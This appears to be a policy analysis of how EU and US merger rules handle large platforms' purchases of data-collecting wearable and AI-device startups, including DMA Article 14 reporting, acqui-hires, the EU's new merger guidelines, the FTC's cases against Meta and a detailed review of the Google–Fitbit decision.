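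Article 14 of the Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to purchases by gatekeepers, the large platforms the Commission has designated for special duties. They include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. Gatekeepers must inform the Commission before they complete a merger or acquisition if the other company provides digital services or enables the collection of data. No turnover or price threshold applies. A maker of recording pendants meets the data condition even if it has sold only a few hundred of them.

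Gatekeepers reported 3 deals in 2023, 16 in 2024 and 36 in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). Many of the 2025 deals involved AI. The reports can cover very small deals. In October 2025 Apple told the Commission that it was hiring invrs.io's only employee and acquiring some of the company's assets. invrs.io worked on AI-guided design of optical parts for uses including augmented- and virtual-reality devices. The public learned of the deal four months later, from MacRumors' *EU Reveals Apple Made a Tiny Acquisition Last Year* (2026) and the Commission's website.

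Amazon also reported its $80 million purchase of Perceive, which designs processors for laptops and wearables, to the EU under its digital competition rules (Boyce, 2024, *Amazon reports Perceive deal to EU under digital competition rules*). A reported purchase does not have to involve European staff. Apple reported hiring North American employees of the AI company Pointable (Comte, 2025, *Apple reports acquisition of some staff and assets of AI company Pointable*).

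Under the Digital Markets Act (text on EUR-Lex), a gatekeeper that fails to report an acquisition, or reports misleading information about it, risks a fine of up to 1% of its worldwide annual turnover. For a company with $400 billion in sales, the fine could reach $4 billion, so a gatekeeper has good reason to report an acquisition even when it is unsure whether it must.

But Article 14 gives the Commission only information about a deal, not the power to delay it, attach conditions or prohibit it. The gatekeeper does not have to wait for an answer. The Commission passes the details to the member states, which can examine the deal or refer it back if their own laws allow. The think tank Bruegel describes Article 14 and the referral route as two parts of one design, in which gatekeepers would report their purchases and member states would refer the worrying ones. *Illumina–Grail* removed much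 of the referral route, so a state without jurisdiction now receives the details but can neither examine the deal nor refer it.

So far, few deals reported under Article 14 have also reached merger review. Digital Competition (2025), a consultancy whose clients include Amazon, listed 28 deals that gatekeepers had reported, and marked only Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision Blizzard as also notified for merger review. The other 27 may have been harmless, but outsiders cannot tell because the list does not give member states' reasons for not pursuing them.

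### Hiring the team and licensing the technology

A platform can also get much of what it wants from a startup without buying it, by hiring the founders and engineers and paying for a licence to the technology. The startup's investors receive the licence fee. In the United States, a company has to file only if it acquires shares, assets or similar interests. Hiring someone does not meet that test, and a licence generally counts as an asset purchase only if it is exclusive.

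Google made such an arrangement for wearables in January 2025, when it agreed to pay the Taiwanese manufacturer HTC $250 million. Some of HTC's headset and glasses engineers moved to Google, which also received a non-exclusive licence to HTC's technology. Google reported the deal under Article 14. The European Commission cites it as a purchase of talent and notes that such deals do not always involve shares or assets. Whether such a deal counts as a merger under EU law depends on the facts of each case.

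In March 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI company Inflection, including two of its founders, and paid about $650 million, mainly for a licence. The CMA, the German authority and the Commission all regarded the deal as a merger despite its form, but only the CMA had the power to review its effects. It cleared the deal. The German authority found that Inflection did too little in Germany to meet the deal-value test. Seven EU member states had asked the Commission to examine the deal, but they withdrew their requests after *Illumina–Grail*, and the Commission dropped the matter.

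A long-term partnership can give a company some of what it would get from an acquisition. In January 2025 FTC staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with the AI developer OpenAI, and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic, another AI developer. The three cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion in total in return for rights that varied by deal, including shares of revenue or profit, some say in the developers' decisions, and access to confidential technical and business information. The developers also agreed to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. The staff warned that such terms could make it harder for the developers to change suppliers and for other startups to get computing power and skilled workers. They did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

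These were partnerships with AI developers worth billions, and a wearable startup might get much simpler terms, but the same method would work for personal data. A platform could supply the AI model for a recording pendant and get the right to learn from the transcripts without owning any shares in the pendant's maker. EU merger control would not apply, because it requires a lasting change in who controls a company. It also would not apply to most of the thousands of small investments that Blankertz and colleagues counted at Google.

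### Bee, Limitless and Q.ai

All three purchases took place before the new US thresholds took effect, so the earlier ones of $126.4 million and $505.8 million applied.

| Rule | Amazon–Bee (July 2025) | Meta–Limitless (December 2025) | Apple–Q.ai (January 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US filing | Unknown, price secret | Unknown, price secret | Due at the reported price, unless an exemption applied |
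| EU turnover test | Almost certainly not met | Almost certainly not met | Not met, as Q.ai had no product on sale |
| German and Austrian value tests | Unknown, price secret | Unknown, price secret | Price high enough, local activity doubtful |
| UK reporting duty | None, as Amazon was not designated | None, as Meta was not designated | Only if Q.ai had a link to the UK |
| Australian mandatory regime | Not yet in force | Not yet in force | Only if Q.ai did business in Australia |
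| DMA Article 14 | Applies | Applies | Applies |

SiliconANGLE's *Amazon buys wearable AI device maker Bee for an undisclosed sum* (2025) noted that the deal had not yet closed when Bee announced it. The companies might have been waiting for an American agency's review, but buyers also delay closing for commercial reasons. Bee was a young company selling a $50 wristband, so its price was probably below the $126.4 million filing threshold. Limitless had raised money and sold products for longer, so its price is harder to guess. Even at $200 million, that deal would have required a filing only if Limitless also had enough sales or assets.

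Apple's purchase of Q.ai may have required no merger filing in most of these places, even though the price, close to $2 billion, was far above any deal-value threshold. Germany, Austria, the UK and Australia all require a local connection, and Q.ai, which had worked in secret on unreleased technology, may have had none. In the United States, the exemption for foreign companies could have applied if Q.ai was legally an Israeli company with few American assets. Apple has not disclosed enough about Q.ai's structure for an outsider to know whether the exemption applied.

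American merger filings are confidential, so companies may have filed even when no filing is publicly known. Web searches turn up no Article 14 report for Bee, Limitless or Q.ai, but news outlets cover only some of those reports.

The Limitless deal would have been the easiest for a European authority to call in, because the company had customers in the EU until the day of the sale. Italy's six-month period would have run until June 2026. To call in the deal, the Italian authority would have needed evidence of a risk to competition in Italy, where Limitless was about to delete its customers' accounts.

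### The case against wider thresholds

Wider thresholds would make more companies pay for reviews that find nothing wrong. The American filing fee is $35,000 for a deal of $150 million and $440,000 for one of $2 billion, according to Honigman's *New 2026 HSR Thresholds to Take Effect Mid-February*. Lawyers and document searches often cost more than the fee. These sums are small for Amazon, but many deals in the FTC's study were worth only a few million dollars. A buyer would probably recover some of the cost by paying the startup's owners less.

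Delay can do more damage, because an in-depth investigation adds months to the first waiting period. A startup running out of cash may lose its engineers while it waits. Humane was close to this position when HP bought its technology. The risk that an authority will block the deal may also put off investors.

Companies also want to know before they sign whether an authority can review their deal. In a law-firm commentary, Caspary, Nigro and colleagues (2024) welcomed the *Illumina–Grail* judgment as a victory for legal certainty, since the Commission had claimed it could review deals below every threshold, even after closing. National call-in powers bring back some of that uncertainty, and a buyer may face several at once, each with its own conditions and deadlines. A fixed deal-value test is more predictable, though parties can argue about the value of a conditional payment or how much local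 activity is enough.

The argument about cost is stronger against a lower threshold for every company than against a duty that applies only to a few large platforms. The FTC's 616 deals come to about 62 a year, while all American companies together have recently made roughly 2,000 merger filings a year. Gatekeepers already prepare a few dozen Article 14 reports a year for the EU. Reading a short report takes little work, and an authority could save full reviews for the few deals that involve a likely competitor or an unusual store of data.

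Digital Competition opposes even a targeted change for now. It argues that Article 14 works as intended and that the Commission should not turn it into a duty to seek approval. Instead, it proposes that the Commission ask national authorities why they did not refer a reported deal, and publish their explanations beside the deal on its website. This would not stop any purchase, but for a deal like Amazon's purchase of Bee, outsiders could see whether an authority had considered the transcripts and found no problem, or had no power to examine them.

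## How authorities judge an acquisition of data

Once an authority has the power to review a deal, it must decide whether acquiring the startup's data would weaken competition. The European Commission has considered this question since at least 2008.

### Four earlier data mergers

DoubleClick placed adverts on other companies' websites and recorded how people responded. When Google bought it, the Commission asked whether Google could combine those records with its search data to gain an advantage rivals could not match. It cleared the deal in 2008 because DoubleClick's contracts limited what it could do with the data, and because competitors such as Microsoft and Yahoo could assemble similar data.

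In Facebook–WhatsApp (2014), the Commission asked whether Facebook would use WhatsApp's data to target its adverts better. It found that even if Facebook did, plenty of data useful to advertisers would remain outside Facebook's control. It left privacy concerns to data-protection law.

In Microsoft–LinkedIn (2016), the business-software company Salesforce feared that Microsoft would deny its rivals LinkedIn's data on people's careers. The Commission found that rivals could compete without the data and cleared the deal after Microsoft made commitments about its software.

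In Apple–Shazam (2018), the European Commission examined whether Apple could use data from Shazam, an app that identifies songs, to find customers of rival music services and persuade them to switch. It cleared the deal without conditions because the data was not unique and would add little to Apple's ability to do this.

The European Commission did not require any of the four buyers to keep data separate. It usually found that rivals could get similar data or manage without it. This was plausible for web browsing and song requests, which many companies record, but few companies hold years of someone's conversations at home. The Commission is free to decide differently about those conversations because, as it notes in its April 2026 draft guidelines, its findings in one case do not bind it in the next, even in the same market.

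Facebook–WhatsApp also shows the risk of relying on a buyer's forecast. Facebook had told the Commission that it could not reliably match WhatsApp accounts with Facebook accounts. It began linking them in 2016, and the following year the Commission fined it €110 million for giving misleading information. The clearance stood because the Commission had also considered what would happen if Facebook combined the data.

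### Loss of a future rival

A platform that buys a device startup may remove a company that would have competed with it later. The purchase can also remove the platform as a future rival to the startup, if the platform was about to launch a similar device.

Under the April draft, the Commission must establish that, in the market in question, existing competitors do not effectively restrain the established company, the future rival already restrains it or could do so significantly in the foreseeable future, and no other potential entrant could take the future rival's place.

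Under the draft, the Commission can also examine whether a deal would damage current rivalry in research, without having to predict a particular future product. This approach applies when the companies' research projects overlap, or when one company's project overlaps with the other's product. The Commission would be concerned about a killer acquisition, and also about a "reverse killer acquisition", in which the buyer drops its own project and keeps the startup's. Even a buyer that finishes both products may harm customers, because it will set both prices.

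The Commission warns in the draft that buyers can have a stronger reason to drop a project early, because they save more of the development cost, as in the fitness-tracker example. The Commission may also consider what the buyer did with products it bought before. An authority could use Gautier and Maitry's records of discontinued products to decide which past purchases to ask about.

Authorities usually lack a reliable picture of how the market would look without the deal. A young company's business plan is a poor forecast of its growth, and other potential entrants may be working in secret, as Q.ai did for about four years.

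### Entrenchment through data

To show entrenchment, an authority must first show that the buyer is already dominant in some market, such as search advertising. It must then show that the startup's data would strengthen that position, that rivals could not obtain comparable data, and that the buyer would not have gained the same advantage without the deal.

The closest precedent is from 2023, when the Commission blocked Booking's purchase of the flight-booking company eTraveli, though the case was not mainly about data. Booking was dominant among online hotel agencies in Europe. The Commission concluded that flight customers would also book hotels with Booking, and that rival agencies would find it harder to win them. Booking challenged the decision in court.

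Flights and hotels were established businesses, so the Commission could study how customers moved between them. A company buying the maker of a recording pendant may not yet have built a way to use conversations to target adverts. The evidence that is usually missing is a measurement of how much the device's data adds to the data the platform already has. Without it, an authority has to rely on the buyer's plans and on economic reasoning.

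### Foreclosure of rivals

Foreclosure can take two forms after a device purchase. The buyer might cut off other companies' access to the startup's data, such as the tracker records that a sleep clinic's app reads. It might also make rival devices work badly with its phone operating system or hide them in its online shop.

An authority has to show that the buyer would be able to disadvantage its rivals, that it would have an incentive to do so, and that competition would suffer as a result. The incentive depends partly on how much the buyer earns from each sale. Suppose a platform earns a commission of 10 on each rival wristband sold in its shop and a profit of 30 on each of its own. If it hides the rival wristbands, it loses 10 on each sale that no longer happens, but gains 30 whenever one of those customers buys its own wristband instead. Hiding them is profitable if more than a third of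 those customers switch.

If each of the platform's own wristbands also supplies data worth 10, the gain per switching customer rises to 40, and hiding the rivals is profitable if more than a quarter of customers switch. An authority that left out the data would underestimate the platform's incentive to hide them.

Sales records from a shop can help authorities estimate how many customers would switch, but the value of the data is harder to estimate. For a very young startup, authorities may also have no evidence that cutting off access to its data would cause harm, because no other company has built a product that depends on it.

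### Lower privacy as lower quality

The argument that privacy is part of a product's quality works only if companies compete on it, and the Commission found such competition in Microsoft–LinkedIn. The German network Xing offered more privacy than its rival LinkedIn, so a deal that marginalized Xing would have reduced users' choice.

An acquisition's effect on privacy is hard to measure. Authorities often ask whether customers would switch if a price rose by 5 or 10%, but there is no agreed measure of a 5% fall in privacy. A change in a company's terms can provide a partial test. When Limitless asked its customers to accept a new privacy policy in December 2025, some may have taken their data and left. Meta could count them, but the number would be hard to interpret because those who stayed also stopped paying a subscription.

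Evidence like this appears only after a deal, so an authority reviewing a proposed deal would have to rely on surveys, customer complaints and the companies' internal discussions of each other's privacy terms.

### The EU guidelines of December 2026

The guidelines that the Commission adopted on 7 December 2026 explain how it will apply the legal test. They do not change the test, as Business Quarter's *Europe overhauls its corporate merger guidelines* (2026) notes, or lower the notification thresholds.

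The guidelines deal with killer acquisitions for the first time and give companies more detail on how to argue that a merger would improve innovation or investment over the longer term. Europa Press' *Bruselas relajará en enero las reglas sobre fusiones* (2026) reports that Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called prices fundamental but wanted the Commission to look beyond them. She added that companies' promises would not be enough, and that the benefits they claimed must be verifiable and reach consumers in Europe.

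Looking beyond price is important when a platform sells devices cheaply to collect data. But the emphasis on long-term benefits also helps the platform, which can argue that its AI will make a startup's device more useful. That benefit would count in the deal's favour only if it depended on the merger. An app connection that the two companies could have agreed on without merging would not qualify.

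The April draft gives entrenchment its own chapter, which the older guidelines did not. In *New Draft EC Merger Guidelines*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb expected the Commission to more readily challenge deals that entrench a dominant company. Some of the draft followed existing practice. In *Draft EU merger guidelines formalising a decade of enforcement practice*, Barbu-O'Connor (2026) describes it as an attempt to codify how the Commission's reviews had developed over ten years.

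Under the draft, when the Commission compares two companies' ability to innovate, it may consider whether each can exploit network effects, the advantages that grow with a company's data or number of users. A separate heading covers access to rivals' commercially sensitive information, which was the concern about Shazam's data.

The Commission's 2008 guidelines stated that vertical and conglomerate mergers are generally less likely to harm competition than horizontal ones. The draft guidelines left this out, and Quinn Emanuel's consultation response, *Draft EU merger guidelines*, urged the Commission to restore it. The statement would help most platforms that buy device startups, because the platform and the startup rarely sell the same product. It is a reasonable generalisation about mergers, but a weaker guide when the buyer is already dominant and has a use for the startup's data.

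### Who can use the Innovation Shield

Under the Innovation Shield, the Commission will normally not object to a deal involving a small innovative company or a research project if the deal meets certain conditions, which depend on how the two companies' activities are related. In the April draft, the shield covers every theory of harm, including entrenchment and foreclosure.

| How the companies are related | Condition in the April draft | Extra route for buying a startup with a research project |
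|---|---|---|
| No activities or projects in the same or closely related markets | None | Not needed |
| One company's project overlaps with the other's existing business | Market share of no more than 40%, and at least three other firms with comparable projects | Yes, unless the buyer is the largest firm in the market or a gatekeeper |
| Both companies' projects overlap | At least three other firms with comparable projects | No |
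| Their research capabilities overlap | Combined share of no more than 25%, both in the field of research and across the industry's research | No |
| One company's project is for a market closely related to the other's business | Share of no more than 40% in the related market | Yes, unless the buyer is the largest firm in the market or a gatekeeper |

Under this draft, gatekeepers lose only the extra routes in the last column and can still use the shield if they meet one of the ordinary conditions. *EU rewrites merger rules to build global corporate champions* (Oren, 2026) describes a broader exclusion in the adopted version, under which the shield does not protect acquisitions by dominant digital platforms, including Google, Apple, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. Either the Commission tightened the rule after April, or Oren's summary simplifies it. Business Quarter reports only that technology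 acquisitions have no blanket exemption.

The difference matters most in the table's first row. A platform could argue that recording pendants and advertising are not closely related, which under the draft would protect the deal even from a claim of entrenchment. The Commission could reply that the markets are closely related because the pendant's data is useful for advertising. If the final text excludes gatekeepers completely, they cannot make the platform's argument.

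Except in the first row, the draft's conditions refer to research projects and capabilities. They therefore fit a company like Q.ai, which had no product on sale, more easily than Bee, which was already selling its wristband.

If a deal loses the shield, the Commission will assess it in the ordinary way, which usually ends in approval. Over the past ten years, the Commission cleared without conditions 95% of the cases it reviewed, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU merger rules target “killer acquisitions” and market power threats* (2026).

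### The American guidelines and two cases against Meta

In February 2025, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson kept in force the US merger guidelines issued in 2023 under President Biden. The guidelines, which do not bind judges, separately address mergers that remove a potential entrant, limit rivals' access to something they need, or entrench or extend a dominant position. Another guideline lets the agencies examine a series of acquisitions together, which is useful when a platform buys many small companies.

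The FTC tested the theory of potential competition when Meta agreed to buy Within, the maker of the virtual-reality fitness app Supernatural. Meta sold the leading headset but had no dedicated fitness app. The FTC argued that Meta would otherwise have built one, and that the purchase removed this future competitor.

In January 2023 a federal judge in California, Edward Davila, refused to halt the deal. He accepted the FTC's definition of the market, its claim that the market was concentrated, and its legal theory, which the Supreme Court has never expressly endorsed. But the FTC had to show a reasonable probability that Meta would have entered the market on its own, which he took to mean noticeably more than 50%. Meta had the money and the engineers, but it lacked experience producing workouts, and its internal discussions had not led to a firm plan. The FTC dropped the case, and Meta completed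 the purchase.

Under the ruling, when a platform buys a device startup, the platform's wealth and technical skill do not prove that it would otherwise have built a rival product. The FTC needs evidence of a specific project, which might be easier to find now that several platforms are developing their own AI devices.

In the second case, the FTC sued Meta in 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, neither of which the agency had challenged at the time. It argued that by buying its rivals, Meta had illegally kept a monopoly in "personal social networking", meaning apps for keeping up with friends and family.

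Judge James Boasberg ruled for Meta in November 2025. The FTC had to prove that Meta was a monopolist at the time of the case, not just when it bought Instagram and WhatsApp. He found that people now spent most of their Facebook and Instagram time watching videos from strangers, and that TikTok and YouTube competed for that time. He counted those rivals and concluded that Meta had no monopoly. The FTC appealed in January 2026, and the appeal is pending.

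Defenders of the original clearances can cite TikTok as proof that a strong new competitor may appear even after a platform buys its closest rivals. But the ruling did not settle whether Instagram or WhatsApp would have competed strongly with Facebook before TikTok appeared. The ruling also makes it risky for an authority to clear a deal and wait, because if the market changes, the authority may be unable to win a monopoly case later, even if the purchase did harm for years.

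The FTC decided in 2026 to seek permanent injunctions in federal court, so it needs stronger evidence at the start. It must now prove the violation to the judge, whereas in the Within case it only had to show that it was likely to succeed later in its own tribunal.

### A hypothetical purchase

Suppose a gatekeeper platform with 70% of search advertising agrees to buy a startup that makes a speech-recording pendant. The platform is testing its own pendant and plans to launch it in a year. The startup has 400,000 users and makes 45% of all recording pendants sold. It stores transcripts, which 30 outside apps use with the customers' permission. Two other companies make similar pendants. Assume that both the European Commission and the FTC can review the deal.

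In the EU, the platform cannot use the Innovation Shield because its prototype overlaps with the startup's existing product, which has a market share above 40%, and only two other firms have comparable pendants. The platform is also a gatekeeper, so it cannot use the extra route for buying startups.

Without the deal, customers could expect to choose between the startup's pendant and the platform's within a year, if the startup survived. An internal document showing that the platform plans to cancel its own prototype would suggest a reverse killer acquisition. Under the April draft, the Commission can rely on a single document if its value as evidence is beyond doubt.

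The platform would probably reply that pendants compete with watches and phone apps that also transcribe speech. On that view, the startup has a small share of a much larger market. The Commission would need evidence of what customers bought instead of a pendant.

The case for entrenchment would depend on a forecast of how many people will use the pendant. Suppose the platform's trial found that adding transcripts raised its yearly advertising revenue from $200 to $220 per user. With 400,000 users, the gain would be $8 million a year, which is too little to strengthen a dominant position much. With 50 million users, it would be $1 billion a year. The Commission would have to show that such growth was likely and that rival advertisers could not get similar data.

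The Commission's theories would also conflict. Evidence that the platform would have launched a successful pendant alone supports the claim that the deal removes a competitor, but it weakens the claim that the deal gives the platform the data, because the platform would have collected conversations anyway. The Commission could still argue that the purchase provides the data sooner, adds the startup's archive and customers, and leaves fewer independent companies from which a rival advertiser could get similar data.

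A more familiar problem is that the platform could weaken the outside apps by withdrawing access to the transcripts, if the apps have no good substitute. The Commission could ask how much the platform would gain from moving the apps' users to its own services. For the privacy theory, the Commission would look for signs that the startup and the platform planned to compete by recording or keeping less data.

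The Commission would have to show that harm to competition was more likely than not, the standard the EU's highest court set in *CK Telecoms* (2023). If it did, the platform would probably offer commitments to keep the apps connected and the transcripts out of its advertising business, as Google did with Fitbit's data. These commitments would not replace the lost competition between the two pendants.

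In the United States, that lost competition would probably be the FTC's best argument too. A prototype with a launch date is the kind of evidence the FTC lacked in Within. The platform would again argue for a wider market, and a judge may accept that argument, as one did in the Instagram and WhatsApp case. Under the Clayton Act, the FTC would need to show only that the deal may substantially lessen competition, not that the platform already has a monopoly in pendants.

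The claim about data would be harder to win. The 2023 guidelines support a theory of entrenchment, but the FTC has little court precedent for applying it to intimate behavioural data. The agency would be asking a judge to block a deal because of what advertisers might pay for users' conversations, most of which have not yet taken place.

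## Google–Fitbit: what the authorities found

Google's purchase of Fitbit was easier to examine than the purchase of a young AI pendant maker would be, because Fitbit had sold trackers since 2009 and had a large store of data, including records of 9 billion nights of sleep listed on its website, according to BEUC. On 1 November 2019, Google agreed to buy the company for about $2.1 billion. Fitbit met the EU's ordinary turnover test because it had worldwide sales of about €1.3 billion, unlike most device startups that platforms have bought since.

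Google notified the European Commission of the deal on 15 June 2020, according to the Commission's decision in *Case M.9660* (2020). The Commission opened its in-depth second phase on 4 August. Google offered commitments on 28 September and improved them on 4 November, after other companies had commented. The Commission cleared the deal with conditions on 17 December. By then it had more than a million internal documents from the two companies and over 150 replies from advertisers, device makers, app developers and health companies.

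### The advertising concern

Fitbit did not sell advertising, so Google's purchase could not remove a competitor from that business. The European Commission treated Fitbit's data as an asset in recitals (numbered paragraphs) 399 to 402 of its decision. Under its guidelines at the time, a merger could harm competition by giving a company so much control over an asset that rivals would struggle to enter the market or grow. The asset included both the data Fitbit already had and its ability to collect more.

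The Commission first compared how much data Fitbit and other device makers held, how varied and valuable it was, and how often new data arrived. It measured volume partly in user-days. A company that gathers data from 10 people on Monday and 13 on Tuesday has 23 user-days. Fitbit's figures are confidential, but the Commission called its number of user-days very significant.

It then asked companies in the advertising business whether the data would be useful to them. Everyone who gave an informative answer said it could be. One gave the example of a company that makes €500 triathlon suits, which can already pay to show its advert when someone searches for triathlon gear. With Fitbit's data, the company could also limit the advert to people who seem to be triathletes. Another respondent suggested that advertisers could pick out people whose heartbeat indicates a higher cardiac risk.

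The Commission's conclusions differed from market to market.

| Market | Google's position | Value of Fitbit's data | Conclusion | Recitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search advertising | Dominant, with over 90% of every national market measured | Possibly valuable | Concern | 434–443, 468 |
| Display advertising (adverts on other web pages) | Some market power, but less than in search advertising | Likely valuable | Concern not ruled out | 434, 442–443, 468 |
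| Technology for buying and selling adverts | Some market power, possibly dominant in parts of some countries | Same as for the adverts it delivers | Concern not ruled out | 434, 442–443, 468 |
| General search | Dominant, with over 90% in almost every country | Less useful than records of searches and clicks | No concern | 471–474 |

The Commission was sure that Google dominated search advertising, but less sure that Fitbit's data mattered there. Several respondents had said that search terms are worth much more to advertisers than any other data. The Commission was more confident about the data's value in display advertising, where advertisers have no search terms to use, but Google was weaker in that market.

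Rivals could not easily match the data, according to recitals 453 and 457. Most of the advertising companies that replied had no equivalent data and said that getting it would take time and a large investment. Other device makers had similar data, but none seemed to offer it for advertising.

The Commission expected the harm to fall on advertisers and the websites that carry their adverts. As Google's rivals weakened, advertisers would have less choice, and Google could charge more or innovate less. People who wear trackers would be affected only indirectly, for example if advertisers passed on their higher costs.

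Google disputed almost every step.

| Google's argument (recitals 420–426) | The Commission's response |
|---|---|
| It had publicly promised not to use Fitbit's health data for adverts | A public promise creates no legal duty, and respondents recalled earlier promises that Google had not kept (footnote 303) |
| Fitbit was only one of many sources of health data | None of Google's advertising rivals had access to an equivalent source (recital 457) |
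| The data could improve only those adverts that brought in at most 0.5% of its search or display advertising revenue | Google might also draw conclusions about people who do not use Fitbit (recital 455) |
| Better adverts are a benefit, so the Commission had to measure the benefit and prove that the harm outweighed it | In the long term, higher prices and less innovation would probably outweigh the benefit (recital 467) |

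The third response is the weakest. If Google could apply what it learned from Fitbit users to everyone else, the 0.5% figure would be far too low, but the Commission did not estimate how well this would work or what it would earn. Its evidence on the value of combining the data was mostly other companies' opinions. Google's competitors had a reason to oppose a deal that might improve Google's adverts. Advertisers' objections deserve more weight because most advertisers expected the deal to hurt them, even though they would benefit from better targeting.

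The Commission did not have to settle the dispute, because Google offered commitments before the Commission had to prove its case. The Commission could accept them if it still had "serious doubts" about the deal and was satisfied that the commitments removed those doubts, whereas prohibiting the purchase would have required it to show that harm was likely. The phrase "cannot be excluded" therefore appears repeatedly in the decision.

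### Access to Fitbit's data and to Android

Fitbit let outside apps and organisations fetch a user's data, free of charge and with the user's consent, through an interface called the Web API. The exercise app Strava and the American insurer UnitedHealthcare both used it. The European Commission considered whether Google might restrict this access to protect its own health business (recitals 503 to 531).

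The Commission accepted that health companies could get similar data from other device makers, but an app serving Fitbit's users could get their data only through Fitbit. One respondent argued that Google was paying a high price for Fitbit and offering to keep the data out of its advertising, so it must expect large profits from something else. This is speculation about Google's motives, but the Commission concluded that Google might have the ability and incentive to restrict access to the data. It was most worried about startups that rely on small amounts of Fitbit data.

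The other access concern was that Google could use Android to put rival smartwatches at a disadvantage. A smartwatch needs a good connection to its owner's phone to show messages or pass readings to an app. Google could keep the best connection software for Fitbit, or leave future improvements out of the open-source version of Android. Phone makers might try to repair the connection for rival watches, but Google could tighten its compatibility rules and withhold its own apps from phones that broke them.

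Degrading the connection could also cost Google money, because some annoyed users would keep their watches and switch to an iPhone. Google submitted a calculation that compared the gains with the losses. The real figures are confidential, but suppose, for illustration, that Google gains 20 from each person who switches to a Fitbit and loses 100 from each person who switches to an iPhone. Degrading the connection would then be profitable if more than five people chose a Fitbit for every one who chose an iPhone.

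The Commission objected that Google had underestimated its gain from each person who switched to a Fitbit. Google assumed that these people were only somewhat more likely than others to buy a second Fitbit, but most of them would probably do so because rival watches would still work badly with their phones. If the gain were 40 instead of 20, degrading rival watches' connection to Android phones would be profitable once more than 2.5 people chose a Fitbit for each one who chose an iPhone. The Commission also found that Android users rarely leave, that an iPhone costs far more than a Fitbit, and that users may blame the watch for a bad connection.

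The Commission concluded in recital 806 that Google would likely have the incentive to degrade the connection between Android phones and rival wrist-worn devices, a firmer conclusion than the one it reached about the Web API. Some evidence favoured Google, which relied on other companies to make most Android phones and had not made rival earphones work badly in order to sell its own. The makers of about half of all wrist-worn devices would have been at risk, although they could still have sold to iPhone owners.

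The Commission rejected a related fear that Google would sell Fitbits below cost to collect more data. It found no such plan, and Google had assumed a profit margin on the devices when it valued the deal.

### Why the Commission rejected the healthcare concern

Unlike Bourreau and colleagues, the Commission did not accept that Google would gain an unfair advantage in health care by combining Fitbit's data with its own.

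In recitals 475 to 496, the European Commission looked at four businesses: data analysis for health companies, patient monitoring, data for medical research, and employers' wellness programmes. Google and Fitbit did not compete in any of them, and neither had more than 5% of any market. Other device makers collected about as much health data as Fitbit, of similar kinds and at similar intervals. The Commission also concluded from Google's internal documents that Fitbit users' data was not central to the purchase, though the public version of the decision omits their contents.

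The Commission cited Amazon's Halo tracker, which had gone on sale in the United States that August, as evidence that large companies were still entering digital health. One new product was weak evidence that competition would last, although the Commission could not have known that Amazon would discontinue Halo in 2023.

In *Google/Fitbit*, a critical commentary published by Wolters Kluwer, the competition lawyer Jay Modrall argues that the Commission treated healthcare and advertising inconsistently. It dismissed the healthcare concern partly because Google and Fitbit did not compete there, but they did not compete in advertising either. The Commission worried about what Google could infer from the combined data in advertising, but did not pursue that question in healthcare. Modrall also doubts that the alternative sources of health data are real substitutes. Medical records, for example,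 may be more accurate than a tracker's readings, but they cover only the short periods when a patient sees a doctor.

The best answer to the inconsistency is that Google had over 90% of search advertising and at most 5% of the healthcare markets. Extra data can strengthen a dominant position only if the company already has one, and a newcomer with better data may make a market more competitive. But this reasoning does little to protect a market that is still forming. By the time a company dominates digital health, it will have had the data for years, and authorities will no longer be able to block the acquisition that supplied it.

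### Where the Commission drew the line on privacy

Some market participants feared that people would find it harder to track how companies used their health data. The European Commission replied in *Mergers* (2020), its press release announcing the clearance, that such concerns are "not within the remit of merger control" and that other regulators have better tools. It pointed to the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which bans processing health data unless the person explicitly consents or another exception applies.

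The line between privacy and competition was less simple in the European Commission's decision than its press release suggests. The Commission left the protection of privacy for its own sake to data-protection law, but it did consider whether the deal would reduce competition on privacy. It found no such effect, for three reasons given in footnote 300. It had no evidence that privacy was important to competition between wearables in Europe. It believed that the GDPR set such high standards that companies had little room to differ on privacy. And Google did not yet sell wearables, so the two companies were not already competing on privacy.

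The Commission also did not treat privacy law as fully resolving its competition concerns. It assumed that Google could lawfully combine the two companies' data, and in recital 412 it concluded that rivals might still find it harder to compete. The advertising concern would have remained even if every user had given valid consent.

Two campaign groups had argued for a broader approach, and the Commission admitted both as interested third parties, according to the European Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* (2020). In its *Submission to the European Commission regarding the proposed acquisition of Fitbit* (2020), Privacy International accepted that enforcing data-protection law is the job of data-protection regulators. But it argued that people give Google their data in exchange for its services, so a company that faces less competition can take more of it. It cited a German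 case in which the competition authority had acted against Facebook for combining users' data from different sources. However, that case concerned abuse of a dominant position, and a merger authority has to predict such conduct before it happens.

BEUC feared that Google would weaken Fitbit's privacy terms, which a Norwegian consumer group had found in 2016 to be better than competitors' in several respects. This is evidence against the Commission's view that companies have little room to differ on privacy, though it dates from before the GDPR took effect in 2018. Even under the GDPR, one company can promise to keep less data than another, because the law sets only a minimum. BEUC also cited a survey in which only 11% of consumers were willing to share health data with technology companies. But neither finding shows that people chose Fitbit for its privacy terms, and the Commission had no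 evidence that they did.

### Should the Commission have examined the whole ecosystem?

A 2019 report for the Commission, *Competition policy for the digital era*, had recommended that authorities reviewing a large platform's purchase instead consider the platform's whole ecosystem, meaning the connected set of products that keeps users and their data with one company. A purchase could strengthen the ecosystem even if the platform gained little in any one market.

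According to Wolters Kluwer, Google–Fitbit was an ideal first test for this approach because it involved phones, watches, operating systems, apps, advertising and health care. Modrall argues that the Commission instead divided these into narrow markets, which made Google and Fitbit appear to overlap very little. For example, the Commission included the Apple Watch in calculating Fitbit's share of wrist-worn devices, although an Apple Watch does not work with an Android phone. If a company makes 15 of every 100 devices and Apple makes 25, that company has 15% of the whole market but 20% of the devices an Android user could use.

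Although the public version of the decision hides Google's plans, recitals 392 to 397 show that the European Commission considered whether the deal would remove Google as a future competitor in watches. It thought Google would have been a weak competitor at first, and that enough other watchmakers would remain. Fitbit itself had been struggling, with only 5–10% of European smartwatch sales. Modrall's further claim that the Commission ignored rumours that Google was planning its own watch is therefore not quite fair.

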